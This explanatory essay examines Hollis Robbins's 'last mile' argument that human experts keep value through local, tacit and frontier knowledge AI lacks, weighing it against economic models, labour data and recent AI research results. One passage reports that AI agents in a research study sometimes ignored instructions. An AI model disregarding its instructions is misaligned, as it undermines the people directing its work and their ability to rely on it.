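# Hollis Robbins's "last mile" argument about human expertise and AI

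## What Robbins means by the last mile

Hollis Robbins is an American literary scholar and former university dean who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect expertise. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, now give anyone with a phone a competent account of almost any subject. Robbins argues that people will therefore stop paying other people for general knowledge but keep paying them for the specific knowledge that the models lack, which she calls the "last mile". She has applied the idea to estate agents and bakers, but mostly to professors.

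Robbins teaches English at the University of Utah and ran its humanities college as dean between 2022 and 2024. She was previously dean of arts and humanities at Sonoma State University (2018–2022) and taught at Johns Hopkins (2006–2018), according to the speaker biography for the University of California's *Systemwide Academic Freedom Congress*. Her best-known specialty, sonnets by African American poets, is a narrow one. She published a book on it, *Forms of Contention*, in 2020 and is now editing an anthology of the poems. Her newsletter, "Anecdotal Value", has the motto "Observations informed by having paid attention for a long time."

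### The image

In a telephone network, the last mile is the wire between the local exchange and the customer's house. Trunk lines carry thousands of calls at once, so the cost per call is very low. The final wire serves one household, and the company has to lay another for the house next door. Parcel firms borrowed the phrase for the trip from depot to front door, where the same thing happens. One lorry moves a thousand parcels between cities, and then somebody has to drive to each address.

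Robbins applies the economics of the last mile to AI. In *AI and the Last Mile 2* (November 2024), she supposes that AI will get better at the standardised "85-95% of decisions", and that the human judgement needed for the rest will become more valuable and harder to scale. A company then has to choose between ever-larger models that still miss local circumstances and a network of local experts whose pay cancels out the savings from automation. A year later, in *Last Mile Education*, she defined the last mile as the final 5 to 15 per cent of what there is to know about a subject, the "local, specific, fine-grained knowledge" that AI cannot supply. The first figure is a share of decisions and the second a share of knowledge, and she offers no measurement for either. It seems safest to take both to mean that the last mile is a small and expensive part of the whole.

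The image fits less well in two other ways. First, the last mile of wire carries the same call as the trunk line, whereas Robbins's expert adds something that was never in the general supply. Second, a telephone company lays the wire to a house only once. If last-mile knowledge works the same way, then once somebody writes it down, the expert has nothing left to deliver. Economists call this codification, which means turning what people know into records that others, or a machine, can use. Much of the dispute over Robbins's argument is about how much last-mile knowledge people can codify and how fast they will do it.

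Others applied the phrase "last mile" to AI before Robbins. Wikipedia's article *Last mile (artificial intelligence)* lists a 2019 paper by Enrico Coiera in a medical journal, and several business uses since. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* uses the phrase for the costly work of customising a general system for each firm that wants one. This is a rival description of the gap Robbins sees, because it treats the gap as an engineering cost that can fall, while she thinks it consists of things a person knows.

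### How the idea moved

Robbins set out the last-mile image in "AI and the Last Mile" (November 2024), an essay on the local expertise that algorithms fail to capture. The sequel, dated 28 November, ties the image to subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level able to make a decision well should make it. The experts in the sequel are a small-town estate agent, a baker and the owner of a plant nursery.

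By February 2025 Robbins had turned to universities and to a stronger kind of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. In "It's Later Than You Think", she calls on every professor to write a memo naming the specific knowledge that he or she has and AGI lacks. The piece reached a wider public through a long excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *It's later than you think* (2025).

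"Last Mile Education: The Syllabus Doesn't Matter" (autumn 2025) joins the two lines of thought, with the professor now in the estate agent's role. The same autumn, Robbins wrote "Your Job Is to Stay Ahead of AI" for a Chronicle of Higher Education forum, *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), by Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues. She writes there that universities used to be the main sites of the world's knowledge and now have responsibility "mostly for the very edges", which they share with industry.

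When Jay Caspian Kang interviewed Robbins for the New Yorker in May 2026, in *Why the Future of College Could Look Like OnlyFans*, she no longer used the phrase "last mile". She spoke instead of "edges of knowledge" and "edge knowledge".

The last mile and the edge of knowledge pose different problems. In the last mile of a network, the difficulty is getting existing goods to a particular customer, whereas at the edge of knowledge the goods do not exist yet. An estate agent who has sold houses in one town for twenty years works in the last mile, far from any research frontier, while a chemist printing a material that nobody has printed before is in the opposite position. Evidence that local bankers or nursery owners beat a central model therefore does little to show that professors can stay ahead of one, and Robbins tends to use the word "specific" for both kinds of knowledge.

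### The French Revolution, in the archive and in print

Robbins's fullest example is a university course on the French Revolution. A chatbot can already give a student the sequence of events, the main figures and the major interpretations, compare this revolution with others, and write practice questions at any hour. Robbins calls this processed knowledge, "what's already been written, analyzed, and incorporated into its training data". She contrasts it with the knowledge of a professor who has studied one village's parish records from 1789 in the archives and seen what the local grievances were. This professor can also describe how Marat's bath smelled, how a guillotine looks up close, and the only known letter between Robespierre and Danton.

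Of these examples, the parish records are the most likely to be missing from print. French communities drew up lists of grievances before the Estates-General met in 1789, and though historians have published many of them, a given village's list may well survive only in a regional archive.

No living professor has smelled the bath in which Charlotte Corday stabbed the radical journalist Jean-Paul Marat in July 1793. A professor can only reconstruct the smell from written accounts of Marat's skin disease and his remedies for it, and a model can draw on the same accounts. A professor can stand next to a guillotine, and no text contains that experience. But the student gets only the professor's description, and descriptions of guillotines are easy to find.

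The letter looks like processed knowledge by Robbins's own definition. If she means the condolence note Robespierre sent Danton in February 1793, after Danton's wife died, biographers have quoted it for generations. Calling it the "only letter known" also implies that scholars have looked for others and written up the result.

So one of the four items clearly supports her claim. The example works better as a description of teaching. Most undergraduates would never think to ask a chatbot whether Robespierre wrote to Danton, and a good professor brings it up unasked, for the student who will care. Robbins makes this point herself with a course on the American Civil War, where one student is interested in emancipation, another in a cannon associated with Louis Napoleon, and a third in Civil War video games, and the professor finds reading for each. But a professor can select and match readings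 to students using only published material, so this skill needs to be defended separately from the claim that the professor knows things the model does not.

Robbins has a stronger example in her own past, which she described to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Hollis Robbins on 19th Century Life and Literature* (2019), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. The Harvard scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. had bought a manuscript at auction, *The Bondwoman's Narrative* by Hannah Crafts, but didn't know who Crafts was or when she wrote it. He published excerpts in the New Yorker. Robbins, who had studied nineteenth-century fiction at Princeton, saw at once that some passages borrowed from Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*. Most of the scholars Gates consulted had missed this. The borrowings helped to date the book.

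This new knowledge came from a reader who knew *Bleak House* and read a manuscript that almost nobody else had read. *Bleak House* is about as processed as a text can be, but the manuscript was scarce, and so, in 2001, was a person able to compare the two. Once somebody has transcribed the manuscript, computers are well suited to comparing it with Dickens.

### Four kinds of knowledge under one name

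"Last mile" covers at least four kinds of knowledge in Robbins's writing, and they behave quite differently when a model comes near them.

Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about particular people, places and circumstances. Robbins gives the example of a property app that rates a Victorian house as excellent value, when the local estate agent knows that the neighbour's garage band plays death metal every Sunday. In another example, a nursery owner knows that gardenias thrive in the town's odd microclimate, even if the planting map suggests otherwise. These facts aren't hard to put into words, but mostly nobody has written them down, because each is useful to only a few dozen people and may be out of date within months.

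Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder uses but has not written down, or cannot fully put into words. The baker who adjusts her sourdough to the humidity, and to how crunchy her regulars want the crust this season, has it, as does the professor who can see that a student is ready for harder material. Robbins does not use the word "tacit" in *AI and the Last Mile 2* or *Last Mile Education*, and she did not use it with Kang. She describes this kind of knowledge but does not separate it from local knowledge. The difference matters because the nursery owner can tell you the fact about gardenias if you ask, but the baker may not be able to explain her adjustments well enough for you to make the same loaf.

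The last mile also includes knowledge in sources that AI has not yet processed. The February 2025 essay lists newly discovered documents, untranslated manuscripts and archaeological evidence. In her piece for the forum by Mounk and colleagues, Robbins adds scholarly databases and archives that most models cannot yet access. This knowledge is already in words, or close to it, and somebody with a scanner and permission can make it available to AI in a week. Robbins would not mind, since she told Kang that if AI can begin to translate Lenape or Miwok, two Native American languages, that is "all to the good".

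Finally, frontier knowledge means findings, sources and interpretations at the edge of a field that are new or known to very few people. "Frontier" and "edge" are both Robbins's words. Her usual example is her own expertise. She says probably three people in the world know as much as she does about the African American sonnet, and she questions language models about it to find where their answers fall short. But knowledge that few people have isn't always new. Robbins published a book on the subject in 2020, and even very rare knowledge can be in a model's training data. A laboratory result from last week, however, is unavailable to any model without access to the laboratory.

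Real cases combine the kinds. While planning a major in Native American studies at Sonoma State, Robbins told a visiting scholar that she did not know who the Native American counterpart was to Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and led others to freedom. The scholar answered that there are a thousand Native Harriet Tubmans. Each of those lives is a local subject. The evidence for it probably lies in unread papers or family memory, and a historian who wrote it up would be working at the frontier. Robbins tells the story as an example of what nobody can standardise or scale, and it may be the best case for grouping the kinds together.

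Robbins's own practice also shows a gap in her definition of processed knowledge. In *Anecdotal Value*, Robbins (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude where in the university scholars already ask the questions that new civics centres claim to have revived. Claude pointed to Black studies. She suspected that it may have known how long that field had been asking them because she had been giving it her own readings on the classical curriculum at historically Black colleges. Whether or not those readings were in its training data, Claude received them from a user. A model can use a document that an expert gives it, so "outside the training data" covers more than the last mile does.

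### The argument in four claims

Taken together, the essays and interviews make an argument with four steps.

1. AI supplies general knowledge. A model can give anyone the established facts and standard interpretations of a subject, at any hour and at any level, and covers more ground than any professor.
2. Some knowledge stays out of AI's reach, because it is local, tacit, shut up in unread sources or still being discovered.
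3. That remainder gains value as the general part becomes free, and people will pay those who hold it.
4. Institutions, universities above all, should reorganise around it, keeping the people who have such knowledge and giving up most of the business of passing on the general kind.

Robbins presents these as a chain in which each step leads to the next, but one step can fail without the others. The least disputed is that AI supplies general knowledge, at least as a description of what students do. Robbins says more than 92% of them use generative AI, and Avinash Collis, in the same Chronicle forum, cites estimates of around 90%. One reader of *Last Mile Education* replied that textbooks had made general knowledge accessible decades ago, and that students went to lectures anyway. That reply doesn't dispute the claim about AI, but it challenges what Robbins concludes from it.

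For Robbins's argument to hold, some knowledge must stay out of AI models' reach long enough for a person to build a career on it. It isn't enough that every model today lacks some knowledge, which is trivially true. The four kinds of knowledge differ considerably in how likely they are to stay out of reach that long.

Scarcity also doesn't guarantee a buyer. The tip about the garage band is worth thousands to someone about to buy the Victorian next door, but it is much less obvious who would pay for the world's third-best knowledge of the African American sonnet. Even a professor who could find a buyer might not need a university to make the sale.

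## Why large models would miss local knowledge

In *AI and the Last Mile 2*, Robbins explains why she expects AI to miss local knowledge, starting with the Catholic principle of subsidiarity. Pope Pius XI wrote in the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931) that it is "a grave evil and disturbance of right order" to give a larger organisation work that a smaller one can do. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made subsidiarity part of European Union law, which means the EU should act only where its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Robbins followed the principle as a dean, leaving to departments whatever their own faculty could best decide, and sometimes called the departments "parishes".

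Subsidiarity is a rule about who should decide, though, and Robbins needs a claim about who has the relevant knowledge. The two often go together, since a priest decides well about his parish because he knows it. But people may also want a decision kept local for its own sake. Robbins writes that some kinds of authority had to stay local "to remain legitimate", and a congregation might want its own priest to rule on the church roof even if Rome knew the roof's condition perfectly. Subsidiarity can also favour the centre. If a central system came to know the parish better than the priest does, the argument from knowledge would support letting Rome decide.

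Robbins concedes that local authority "can fail catastrophically when left unchecked", with Church history as one example, and that local knowledge can be "essential yet flawed". She wants general AI systems to inform local experts without overruling them. Whether the experts would have anything to add depends on what the models can learn.

### The claim about architecture

Robbins claims that the architecture of LLMs "prioritizes finding patterns across vast datasets" over preserving particular local facts. She also makes the stronger claim that as models grow, they "necessarily abstract away" from the details of the last mile.

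The weaker claim is a fair description of training. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict text across an enormous collection. Training adjusts those numbers ten thousand times for a fact that appears in ten thousand documents, but only once or twice for a fact from one county newsletter. But one would expect a larger model to be better at rare facts, because it has more parameters to store them and nothing in this process makes it worse at them.

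*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. The questions came from official statistics, local Reddit forums and local news. The best model answered 56.8 per cent of the narrative questions correctly, and every model scored below 15.5 per cent on the numerical ones. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones. These results support Robbins's claim that a gap exists, but not that it widens as models grow. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well over a year old. Some of the questions also have little to do with what locals know, such as those about a county's cropland fertilisation rate, which few residents could give from memory.

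A bigger problem for the architecture claim is that a model no longer has to rely on what it retained from training. By 2026 AI agents could search the web, read a user's files, and act through email and other accounts the user had connected. The fact about the garage band then only has to be in the text the model reads before it answers. In 2025 a model could already take in a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once, according to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025). Robbins supplied this kind of text on a small scale in 2026, when she gave Claude her readings on historically Black colleges. An estate agency could do so on a large scale by connecting its inbox and viewing notes.

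Web access doesn't always make models more accurate. When Gao and colleagues let models search the web, Gemini's accuracy rose by 13.6 per cent, but the GPT models' accuracy fell by 11.4 per cent. Newer agents presumably search better, but they still can't find a newsletter that no search engine has indexed.

### What the estate agent knows

The property app in Robbins's example rates the Victorian house by its floor area, its plot and recent sales nearby. The local agent, who tells the buyer to look two blocks over, has at least three things the app lacks.

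| What the agent knows | Why a model may lack it | How it could reach a model |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's band plays death metal every Sunday | Nobody has written it down | Noise complaints, neighbourhood forums, the seller's disclosure form, a visit on a Sunday |
| A builder of skateboard parks has bought the café across the street | Buyer and seller keep quiet until the deal is public | Property records, planning applications, local news |
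| The ranch house two blocks over would suit this buyer better | The buyer has told the agent what he wants, but not the app | The buyer describes what he wants, and the model compares the houses |

All of this can be put into words. California's standard disclosure form for sellers, for instance, includes a question about neighbourhood noise. But large models would miss this knowledge for different reasons, which require different remedies.

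Often nobody has recorded local facts. The blogger flotisserie, in *AI's last mile problem in higher ed*, imagines a university that runs its heating and cooling with an AI trained on every facilities manual ever written. The third floor of one building is always hot because of a design flaw from 1974, and the manager who understood the buildings retired last year. Thermometers would show that the floor is hot, but not why, or that the $50,000 renovation keeps losing out to newer projects.

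Sometimes people have recorded the fact and keep it to themselves. The café's owner may have a signed contract in a drawer months before the town hears of it. The agent has a reason for discretion too, because her knowledge is what she sells, and typing it into a property app would give it to her competitors. (She may not always tell the buyer about the band either, as agents usually get paid only when somebody buys a house.)

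In other cases the model has the fact but uses it badly. It might read the noise complaint and still rank the houses by price per square foot.

Better models help only when a model already has the local fact but uses it badly. Otherwise somebody has to record the fact or agree to share it, which may never be worth the effort when so few people would use it. This argument supports Robbins's conclusion better than the one about architecture, and it is closer to her image of the last mile. But the effort required can fall. Neighbours already post complaints online without being paid, and an agent who dictates a few notes after each viewing will have recorded a good deal by the end of the year.

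### Bank loans and job applications

Robbins supports her case mainly with two studies, both of them about automated systems older than LLMs. (She also refers to work by Deloitte and JPMorgan, but gives no titles.)

The banking study is the better fit. It is the *Community Banking Study* (2012) by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. In 2011, community banks held 14 per cent of the industry's assets but 46 per cent of its small loans to farms and businesses (under $500,000 for a farm and under $1 million for a business). They almost always had lower credit losses than other banks, most visibly in downturns. The FDIC thinks the likely reason is relationship lending, in which bankers judge a borrower partly on long acquaintance. The words Robbins quotes about this aren't on the page she cites, but that page makes much the same point.

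The FDIC sorted banks by their loans, deposits and offices, and used a limited geographic range as a stand-in for personal relationships. It did not measure what the bankers knew. In more than 600 counties, community banks had the only bank offices, so some of their borrowers may have had no alternative. Community banks' share of assets had also fallen from 38 per cent in 1984, and by 2011 they were spending 70 cents to bring in a dollar of revenue, while other banks spent 60.

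The figures on commercial property lending are worse for Robbins's argument. The FDIC writes that this lending "exemplifies the type of local knowledge and local decision-making" at which community banks excel. Yet the community banks that specialised in it failed more than twice as often as the average community bank. Those that moved into construction and development loans after 2000 failed almost five times as often between 2006 and 2011. Local knowledge evidently gave them little protection when property prices fell across the country.

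*Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed more than 8,000 people who were unemployed or wanted more work, and more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90 per cent of the employers used recruiting software to make a first cut of applicants or to rank them. For high-skill jobs, 88 per cent agreed that their process rejected qualified people who did not match the exact criteria, and 94 per cent said the same of middle-skill jobs.

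Robbins takes this to mean that automated screening routinely rejected millions of qualified candidates. But the percentages are employers' opinions, and the millions come from an estimate of 27 million "hidden workers" in the United States, a group that includes part-timers who want more hours and people who aren't looking for a job.

The failure also has little to do with local knowledge. An employment gap is visible on the CV, and the software rejects the applicant for it because an employer set it up that way. Fuller and colleagues recommend configuring the software to look for relevant skills instead, which head office can do.

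Neither study involved a language model. The studies give some reason to think that decisions suffer when a system uses only a few standard fields. An LLM can read a loan officer's notes or a whole CV, and it may make different mistakes with them, but finding out would require testing one.

### The case for head office

Economists will recognise Robbins's argument from Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because so much of what a planner would need is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is spread among millions of people. They can't send it all to the centre in time, and they can't put some of it into words, so he concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

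Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this. They model a firm, such as a café chain, with a head office and local managers. Each manager can put effort into things no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns her café, she has more reason to learn, because she could still use the knowledge if she fell out with head office. If head office owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them. As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is better in the model, because head office can do nothing with a café without her.

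AI changes the result through two channels, and one is codification. Hayek's shopkeeper knew which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, and Walmart's head office can now work it out from sales data. Once the manager's knowledge is in the records, head office can own it along with the ovens. With two managers, central ownership is then sure to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when head office directs the cafés together, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that effort's value she could realise alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the yield by more than 60 per cent.

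The other channel is processing capacity. Hayek's planner would have drowned in reports even if everybody had filed them. If the chain has N cafés and head office can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, coordination must multiply the yield about twelvefold if a head office can follow ten of them. If AI lets the head office follow all 100, coordination only has to raise the yield by just over 20 per cent.

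One of their examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties it should push and when it should hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the co-founder. Robbins's baker, who adjusts her sourdough to the humidity, would have had little use for that skill there. The company hadn't captured this kind of skill but needed less of it, because a chain sells much the same cookies everywhere. That still doesn't serve customers who want this season's crust from a particular baker.

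Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may struggle with rare cases and idiosyncratic tastes, that people are often better at reading faces and voices, and that the law may require a human to decide. They expect these situations to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. It describes a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings. She experiences these cues as one impression and couldn't list them. A model trained on records of such meetings gets only what somebody chose to record, which might include the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake.

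The institute admits that people used to talk about driving in the same way. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that studying the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. The institute answers that driving is mostly physical, whereas the bank manager interprets another person. That may be so, but the bank wants to know who will repay, and the institute offers no evidence that a model would be worse at predicting this than the manager.

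Its argument that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts is stronger. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. AI could not have codified the demand beforehand, because there wasn't any yet. But this is an odd example to use in defence of local knowledge, since Morita was Sony's co-founder and was overruling the rest of the company. The institute is also mainly arguing against replacing markets with planning, and Walmart would still compete with other shops however much it centralised.

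Robbins could make a simpler reply, which is that local facts go out of date. The band splits up, the skateboard park opens, and last year's record is wrong. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, build an economic model around this sort of decay. By "last mile" they mean a final stretch of automation after which AI would need no more human help, and they argue that it never comes. In their model, people check AI output, handle exceptions and update the rules, which adds to a stock of AI capability. Each year a fraction δ of the stock becomes obsolete because tools, circumstances or standards have changed. The share of all labour that goes into this work in the long run is

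s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − a)(r + δ))

where γ measures how strongly output responds to capability, a is capital's share of production and r is the discount rate. With γ at 0.05, δ at 0.15, a at 0.35 and r at 0.04, the share is 5.7 per cent. Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 combinations from ranges like these and got an average just under 6 per cent.

Ansari and colleagues chose the ranges for δ and γ without measuring either value. They also come close to assuming their conclusion, because only human labour can replenish the stock in their model, so people must keep working as long as any of it decays. They leave out the case where AI agents do some of the checking, which might give people less to do.

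Two of the four authors also have a business interest in the answer. Ansari is the founder and chief executive of micro1, and Esposito is its chief economist, according to Ansari and colleagues on the company's website. The company supplies AI laboratories with data and evaluations from human experts. *Ali Ansari*, micro1's profile of its founder, puts the company's annualized revenue at more than $200 million.

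Local knowledge goes out of date, which is still a real difficulty for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig because their model leaves it out. Head office needs fresh local knowledge, and by their own reasoning a manager who doesn't own her café has less reason to find it. How much this matters depends on the kind of fact. Every sale at Walmart updates the record of who buys peppermint ice cream, with no expert involved, but somebody has to listen to the garage band to keep knowledge of it current.

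### Younger and older workers

If AI has trouble copying tacit knowledge, workers who have plenty of it should be doing better than beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such differences in ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers. In August 2026 they extended the data to June of that year. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. That puts the exposed group about 19 per cent behind, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

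*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists' summary of the revision, connects this to the type of knowledge a job needs. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. Selingo's *What Is College for in the Age of AI* quotes Brynjolfsson's explanation that senior workers "learn tricks of the trade that maybe never get written down".

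Brynjolfsson also argues, with Hitzig, that AI is recording the tricks. Both claims can be true if tacit knowledge protects people only until a system has enough data on their work. In an earlier study of customer support, which Ansari and colleagues cite, Brynjolfsson and two other economists found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent on average, and by much more for less experienced staff. The software had probably passed some of the veterans' know-how on to the beginners.

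In *The Canary in the Classroom*, Robbins took the first version of the payroll study as showing that AI was making it harder for young people to find work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't go that far. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and when they account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the economists set them up.

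Caution about hiring could also explain part of the pattern. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and firms that are unsure of the future usually stop recruiting before they let experienced staff go. Beginners are also expensive. A former manager told Selingo that new graduates at the financial firm Raymond James took roughly 18 months to pay off. Neither point explains why experienced workers gained ground in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, so Brynjolfsson's explanation may well be partly right. But much of that knowledge is about a trade rather than a place. An experienced programmer can use hers at a firm in another city, whereas an estate agent who moves has to get to know a new set of neighbours.

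## Whether human experts can stay ahead at the frontier

Professors are expected to publish what they find, while an estate agent can keep what she knows to herself. Once a finding is in print, it can enter a model's training data or turn up in a web search. Scholars who want to stay ahead of AI therefore have to keep finding new things, and Robbins wants professors to show that they can.

### The faculty memo

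In a February 2025 essay that Marginal Revolution excerpted, Robbins proposes that each professor write a memo answering three questions: what specific knowledge they have that AGI does not, what insights or capabilities they can offer that exceed AGI's, and which students would benefit enough to pay to learn from them. She argues that a professor without "concrete, defensible answers" has no place in the institution. Deans would put every course through a similar test.

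The excerpt doesn't specify who would judge whether a professor knows more than AGI. A dean trained in literature can't assess a topologist's claim, and the topologist's colleagues have an interest in protecting their own jobs. The obvious check is to ask a model the professor's questions and see what it gets wrong. But a memo describing the professor's knowledge in enough detail to check would also help put that knowledge into a form a machine could use.

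Robbins would keep professors who do original research "beyond AGI capabilities", those who teach sophisticated physical skills and the use of advanced equipment, and those who work with undiscovered sources or develop interpretations that surpass AGI's.

For scientists, the role is more modest than "original research" suggests. The laboratory faculty Robbins describes "validate AGI-generated research proposals" and train students on the equipment, so AGI generates the ideas and the scientists test them. In the humanities, she groups a scholar who has a manuscript no model has been trained on with one who has a new interpretation of *Moby-Dick*. The first keeps that advantage only until somebody scans the manuscript, while the second has to interpret the novel better than a model trained on it and most of the criticism.

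### Sonnets and sea voyages

Robbins told Kang that she had spent much of her time testing models on her specialty, the African American sonnet. She didn't tell him what she found, and she does not appear to have published her questions, the models' answers or a score. A record of the same questions put to each new model since 2023 would show how fast the edge is moving.

The closest thing to a published result comes from a 2023 interview Robbins gave to Brown University. The eighteenth-century poet Phillis Wheatley wrote a poem about a dangerous sea voyage, and ChatGPT interpreted it as being about her own crossing from Africa to America, a connection Robbins called facile. Wheatley had been reading about the voyages of Odysseus, Jonah and Paul, and was placing herself in a literary tradition.

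But Robbins was also criticising a human scholar, David Waldstreicher, who had suggested the same reading in a new biography of Wheatley. On this question, ChatGPT did about as well as a published expert. Robbins's own reading relies on Homer and the Bible, which are in every model's training data. And one answer from a 2023 model is poor evidence about models three years later.

Robbins's more recent exchange with Claude about civics centres, in April 2026, counts against her argument. She asked why a white paper calling for such centres ignored Black studies, although it mentioned Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King. Claude answered that the field is "named for a people, not for its questions", so people searching by question would miss it. Robbins agreed and built an essay around this analysis. She had come up with the question and had given Claude some relevant readings beforehand.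 Still, in her memo she asks for insights that exceed AGI's, and Claude supplied one in a field next to her own that she thought worth publishing.

### If AGI is as good as people at everything

The February 2025 essay starts from the premise that the AGI systems then launching could "reason, learn, and solve problems across all domains, at or above human level", as quoted in the newsletter Today in Tabs. If that is literally true, it's hard to see who could do research that they couldn't.

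Part of the difficulty is that "human level" is ambiguous. A leading scholar can be far above the level of a competent graduate, but nobody could write a successful memo if the phrase means the level of the best person in each field. Robbins presumably means something closer to the competent graduate, since she expects 30 to 40 per cent of faculty positions to survive.

Robbins could also say that intelligence isn't enough. A system might reason better than any historian but not have read a particular box of papers, or design a better experiment than any chemist but be physically unable to run it. These replies work even if AI isn't bad at anything, but only as long as nobody scans the papers or builds a robot to run the experiment.

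Another reply is that the frontier moves. In the Brown interview, Robbins said that predictive language models are boring because they have no slang. The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* takes her to mean that models will always be behind the times, since they can copy slang but not invent it. By the same reasoning, a model learns only past scholarship. This reply works as long as people are moving the frontier, but if AI makes discoveries too, professors may have to catch up with it.

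New Savanna's *Poetry in humans and machines* (2026) gives a possible biological reason why people might stay ahead, in response to an essay by Robbins on whether a model's poetry can be great. It suggests that a language model could at most simulate the neocortex, which has 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so a poet with a whole brain should find paths that a model can't. But most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and neuron counts are a poor guide to what a model can write.

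Today in Tabs makes the opposite complaint, that Robbins overstated what AI could do. The newsletter points out that, more than a year after the essay, Kang could easily have checked Robbins's claim about AGI and didn't. The newsletter doesn't check it either. If the complaint is right, professors have less to fear and Robbins can more easily argue that they will stay ahead, but she loses her reason for demanding the memo immediately. By the autumn of 2026 there was much better evidence about what AI could do in research.

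### Original research

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

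An unsolved problem is at the frontier by any definition, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that research is safe because it is original. A mathematician who had written Robbins's memo in September and offered her half-finished solution to one of the 372 problems might well have had to rewrite it in October. The model produced nothing on more than 3,600 other problems, but she can't know which of those the next model will solve.

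Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Somebody still has to work out which of the 722 papers matter and what other mathematicians can build on them. This may need a good mathematician, but whoever does it is following the model rather than working ahead of it.

AI has done worse at research on AI itself. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents did the engineering and wrote papers, but the researchers who wrote the original submissions reviewed those papers and rejected them. The agents sometimes ignored instructions and struggled with critical parts of the research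 beyond the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures when they tried again with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

Two questions is a small sample, and an author who has already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But the researchers had no obvious reason to want the agents to fail. They belong to CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project that had earlier put an agent-built app in the App Store, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

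The rejections support Robbins's claim that people can still be ahead, though this kind of lead may not last. Once the original authors publish, the next models can learn from their papers, and the authors will need something new for next year's memo.

AI companies already leave much of their research to models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions could still include all the important ones. If so, a few people with excellent judgement would stay ahead, but that is much less than Robbins needs for a university.

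Mathematics may also be unusually easy for AI, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. A reading of Wheatley can't be checked this way. That probably makes it harder to train a model to produce good readings, but it also makes it harder for a professor to show a dean that her reading is better than the model's.

Staying ahead also requires new experts. Kang suggested to Robbins that his daughter would have to know the foundations of chemistry, even if AI knows them too, to understand where the edges are. Robbins replied that a mentor would skip Chemistry 101 and "quickly move to where the edges are", because students will arrive with a different baseline. Kang remembered being completely unprepared for an upper-level religion course in his first year. His worry seems right, and the problem gets worse if AI speeds up research, because every discovery adds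 to what a student must learn before reaching the edge.

### Equipment and physical skill

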